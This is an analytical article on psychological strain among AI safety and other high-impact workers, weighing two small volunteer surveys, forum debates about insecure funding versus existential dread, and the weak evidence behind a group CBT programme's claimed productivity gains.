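Hepburn was one person in an unusual position, and many of the people who wrote to him afterwards had also had trouble with funders. Surveys cover more people, though the two most relevant are small and anyone could choose to take part. Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, which makes free psychological tools, ran the larger one. Greenberg described it in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems.

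### Clearer Thinking's survey

Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who worked, or had worked, on "high-impact problems" to take an anonymous survey. Its examples of such problems included AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. The survey took about five minutes without the optional parts.

Greenberg says that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. The episode summary in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent ticked six psychological challenges from a list.

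| Challenge | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Feeling guilty | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

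Some of the percentages depend heavily on the wording. Greenberg pointed out that burnout can mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% can't all have been unable to work. A list also reminds people of problems they wouldn't otherwise bring up. When respondents described their challenges in their own words, only about 9% mentioned death and about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships. A couple of people complained that the question about how hard the work was on their mental health had no option for people it had helped. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem.

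No separate results for AI safety have turned up. It's plausible that people in AI safety are about as strained as the rest of the sample, or more so, but the published figures can't confirm that.

### What volunteers' answers can show

With 80 respondents, the burnout figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way from random error alone. That would be tolerable if Clearer Thinking had surveyed a random sample of the field, but people chose whether to answer a survey advertised as being about psychological challenges. A larger sample recruited the same way wouldn't fix that.

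If only 30% of everyone eligible had experienced burnout, but they were a little over three times as likely as other people to take part, the survey would still give 59%. It would also give 59% if the true rate were 75% and people with burnout were about half as likely to take part, perhaps because they had stopped reading the forum or couldn't face another form. The first case seems more likely, since people without any difficulties had little reason to take part. Nobody has measured either effect, so there's no sound way to correct the figure.

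Several dozen people doing this sort of work said in the survey that they had experienced burnout, which is enough to justify offering them help. The order of the problems is also somewhat informative. Trouble switching off was about three times as common as fear of death, and only a strange pattern in who volunteered to respond would reverse that. Imposter syndrome and burnout were one percentage point apart, which is too close to show which is more common.

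### Australia and New Zealand

An earlier survey, from 2024, focused on AI safety in the region where AISS had been based. A local organiser held 35 interviews of about an hour each, drew up a list of career barriers from them, and then asked people to rate those barriers in a survey. Of the 37 respondents, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

Thirty-six people answered the two questions about wellbeing. Twenty-six said they had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, including 14 who said often or always. Eighteen said they often or always experienced low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure, and one said never.

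The organiser said they were not a trained social scientist or statistician. The wellbeing questions also have no baseline. Plenty of people feel self-doubt at least sometimes while pursuing any career, and the survey can't show how many of these 36 people would have felt better in a different one. More than half of the respondents didn't yet have a job in the field, so the results reflect trying to get in more than working there.

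The worst barriers were mundane ones, with a lack of well-paid local jobs averaging 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5 and a lack of mentorship averaging 3.03. Difficulty getting careers advice averaged 1.75. Fear of AI wasn't among the 15 barriers, so the results don't show how it compares. One commenter said the results broadly matched earlier surveys of what keeps people from getting involved in effective altruism, in which people also often cited too few jobs and a lack of close friends in the movement. That makes the loneliness seem less specific to AI safety.

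### Frightening work or insecure work

People disagree about why the numbers are so high. In a discussion of Greenberg's results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter questioned whether work on catastrophic risk is unusually harmful. They thought that attributing distress to the importance of the work was flattering, and that long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of it. Early-career academics work under the same conditions and also report a lot of distress.

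The commenter used GPT to find figures for academics, and the resulting table mixes studies that measured different things. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is a much less strict criterion than scoring above a threshold on a symptom questionnaire, so the table can't show which group is worse off. Greenberg and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, refer to questionnaires for anxiety disorder and depression. If Clearer Thinking published those scores, someone could compare them with academics' scores on the same questionnaires.

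Another commenter replied that academics suffer from bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter argued that if people in AI safety are about as distressed without those pressures, the subject itself must be causing some of the distress. The commenter thought constant exposure to possible catastrophe could build up into something like the trauma of people who work with victims.

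That reply's premise about security is weak, because a well-funded field can still employ people a few months at a time. The first commenter cited a dataset of 647 people who had completed fellowships in AI safety or governance, of whom 21.5% had done more than one. They also cited a cohort of 18 people whom MATS followed up five months after their extensions ended, when six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. That cohort is tiny, and some fellowships pay well. But many of these positions last three to five months and end in another application, whereas a postdoc tends to last for years. Getting in is also hard. MATS made offers to only about one in twenty applicants for its summer 2026 round.

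More money wouldn't quickly solve this. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that organisations lack senior people to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision, even when they have the funding for more staff. Some interviewees also suggested four-week work trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates. The trials might well give more people a chance, but more people would also be turned down.

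There is evidence on the other side. Rodriguez spoke to therapists whose clients mostly work on existential risks, and they described a constant, low-grade state of emergency in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to stop working. Some clients later swing between frantic work and collapse. One survey respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A permanent contract wouldn't obviously relieve that feeling. These therapists see only people who came for help, so they can describe the problem better than they can estimate how common it is.

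The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov published similar observations in 2023, before either survey. His cases, which he disguised, seem to include both kinds of trouble. One client was so anxious about how little time might be left that she went to a therapist, who treated the fear as irrational and made it worse. A student thought about AI safety constantly, burnt out, and became depressed because he could no longer work on it. But another case is a graduate who applied to several organisations, was rejected by all of them, and took an unrelated job to pay the bills, a problem that aspiring historians also face.

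Insecure funding and a sense that the work is urgent probably both contribute to the strain, and each could make the other worse, because losing a grant feels worse if you think the work is urgent. Hepburn's account is mostly about uncertain funding. Separating the causes would require comparing AI safety workers on short contracts with those in permanent jobs, and with people on similar contracts in ordinary machine learning. Neither survey's published results are broken down by type of contract. If insecure funding causes most of the strain, longer grants would help more than therapy.

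### Help available in 2026

Respondents to Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name it as the most helpful kind of help. People also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field and to act on early signs of burnout, such as poor sleep.

Finding a suitable therapist can be difficult. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, often involves weighing the evidence for a worry. Greenberg thinks this is a poor approach for people who have already studied the evidence on AI risk and concluded that the danger is real. Ivanov's anxious client ran into roughly the same problem. Directories such as the EA Mental Health Navigator, which lists about 80 providers, are meant to help. But one AI safety worker said the existing directories hadn't been much use in their search for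 a therapist, and wanted a vetted list of clinicians with experience of such clients.

A cheaper alternative is the CBT Lab, run by the charity Rethink Wellbeing. The charity's *12 weeks to feel better and do more good* describes online groups of six to eight people, led by volunteers whom the charity trains and supervises. Participants spend four to six hours a week on the programme for eight weeks, including practising CBT techniques between sessions, and meet again in week 12. The material covers perfectionism and existential dread as well as ordinary stress. The charity's operations lead said in 2026 that a grant allowed it to offer the programme free, and that AI safety would be one of its main targets for a round it hoped to start in November.

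The volunteers aren't therapists, so the groups can't replace treatment for someone who is seriously ill. But besides teaching techniques, the groups offer regular company, which AISS's one-to-one health coaching did not.

### The extra productive hours

The operations lead also said that the programme could add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. This claim is based on participants' own reports before and after the programme. In the 2023 study, Rethink Wellbeing followed 42 people in seven groups and found an increase of about nine hours a week after 12 weeks, though elsewhere it gives a range of five to nine hours for that year. The charity later reported gains equivalent to eight hours among people who completed the 2024 programme, and says it has replicated its main results for a third year.

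Repeating the study makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't remove a bias that recurs each time. As with Gestal's clients, some participants would have recovered anyway. Those who finish have just put 30 or 40 hours into the programme and may want to believe it worked. Those who got nothing out of it are more likely to have left before the last questionnaire. A comparison group would deal with much of this. *Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (2026), a paper that the charity's programme evaluation led to, has no such group, as the full title includes the term "single-arm".

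Rethink Wellbeing said in its first-year update that it aimed to run a randomised trial in 2024. It has also registered a study comparing different versions of its programme, to find out whether a cheaper one works as well. That comparison can show which version is better value, but it can't show how participants would have fared without the programme unless one group gets none. No results from a randomised trial have turned up. The charity had a good opportunity to run one in 2023, when more than 350 people applied. It could have drawn lots for the places and sent the same questionnaires to everyone who missed out.

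Even if the 2023 gain in hours is real, whether it is good depends on the person, because roughly half of it came from people working longer. That may be a sign of recovery in someone who had been too depressed to work, but for someone who can't switch off, another four or five hours a week could be the problem coming back.

How long the gain lasts also matters. The programme takes 32 to 48 hours over eight weeks, not counting the reunion. A participant who gains four hours a week would need 8 to 12 weeks to make up that time, and one who gains eight hours a week would need 4 to 6 weeks. The 2023 measurement at week 12 came only about a month after the weekly sessions ended. Feeling better is a benefit even if participants never make up the time, but a funder who is paying for productivity would want a follow-up after six months or a year.

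### Why some coaches hear from so few people

Many people appear to be struggling, yet some providers have seen little demand. One coach with nearly five years of professional practice said that, outside conferences, they had received perhaps a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community and had coached fewer than half of those people. The coach concluded that there were enough coaches and therapists, but that the people who needed them weren't getting in touch. Gestal also had plenty of free hours in 2021.

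Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead thinks the problem is reaching people. The charity advertises mainly on forums, in Slack groups and through organisations where it already knows someone, so it misses people outside them. This fits Linsefors's recollection that many respondents to the 2021 AISS survey had asked for help that already existed.

It's impossible to tell from a dozen inquiries which explanation is right without knowing how many people had heard of the coach. If 60 had, one in five got in touch, and the coach mainly needs more publicity. If 800 had, only 1.5% did, and more publicity would achieve little. Employers could find out by asking all their staff, including those who never read the forum, whether they had wanted help in the past year, which services they knew of, and why they hadn't used them. Better still, a provider could offer the same free sessions to a random half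 of a group of organisations and compare sign-ups with the other half.

The answers might have other explanations. Some people may already have an ordinary therapist, be unable to pay, or not want to confide in someone who moves in the same small professional circle as their employer and funders. The 350 applications to Rethink Wellbeing suggest considerable demand for some kinds of help, so a quiet year for one coach, who admits to marketing themselves gently, is weak evidence that people don't want help.
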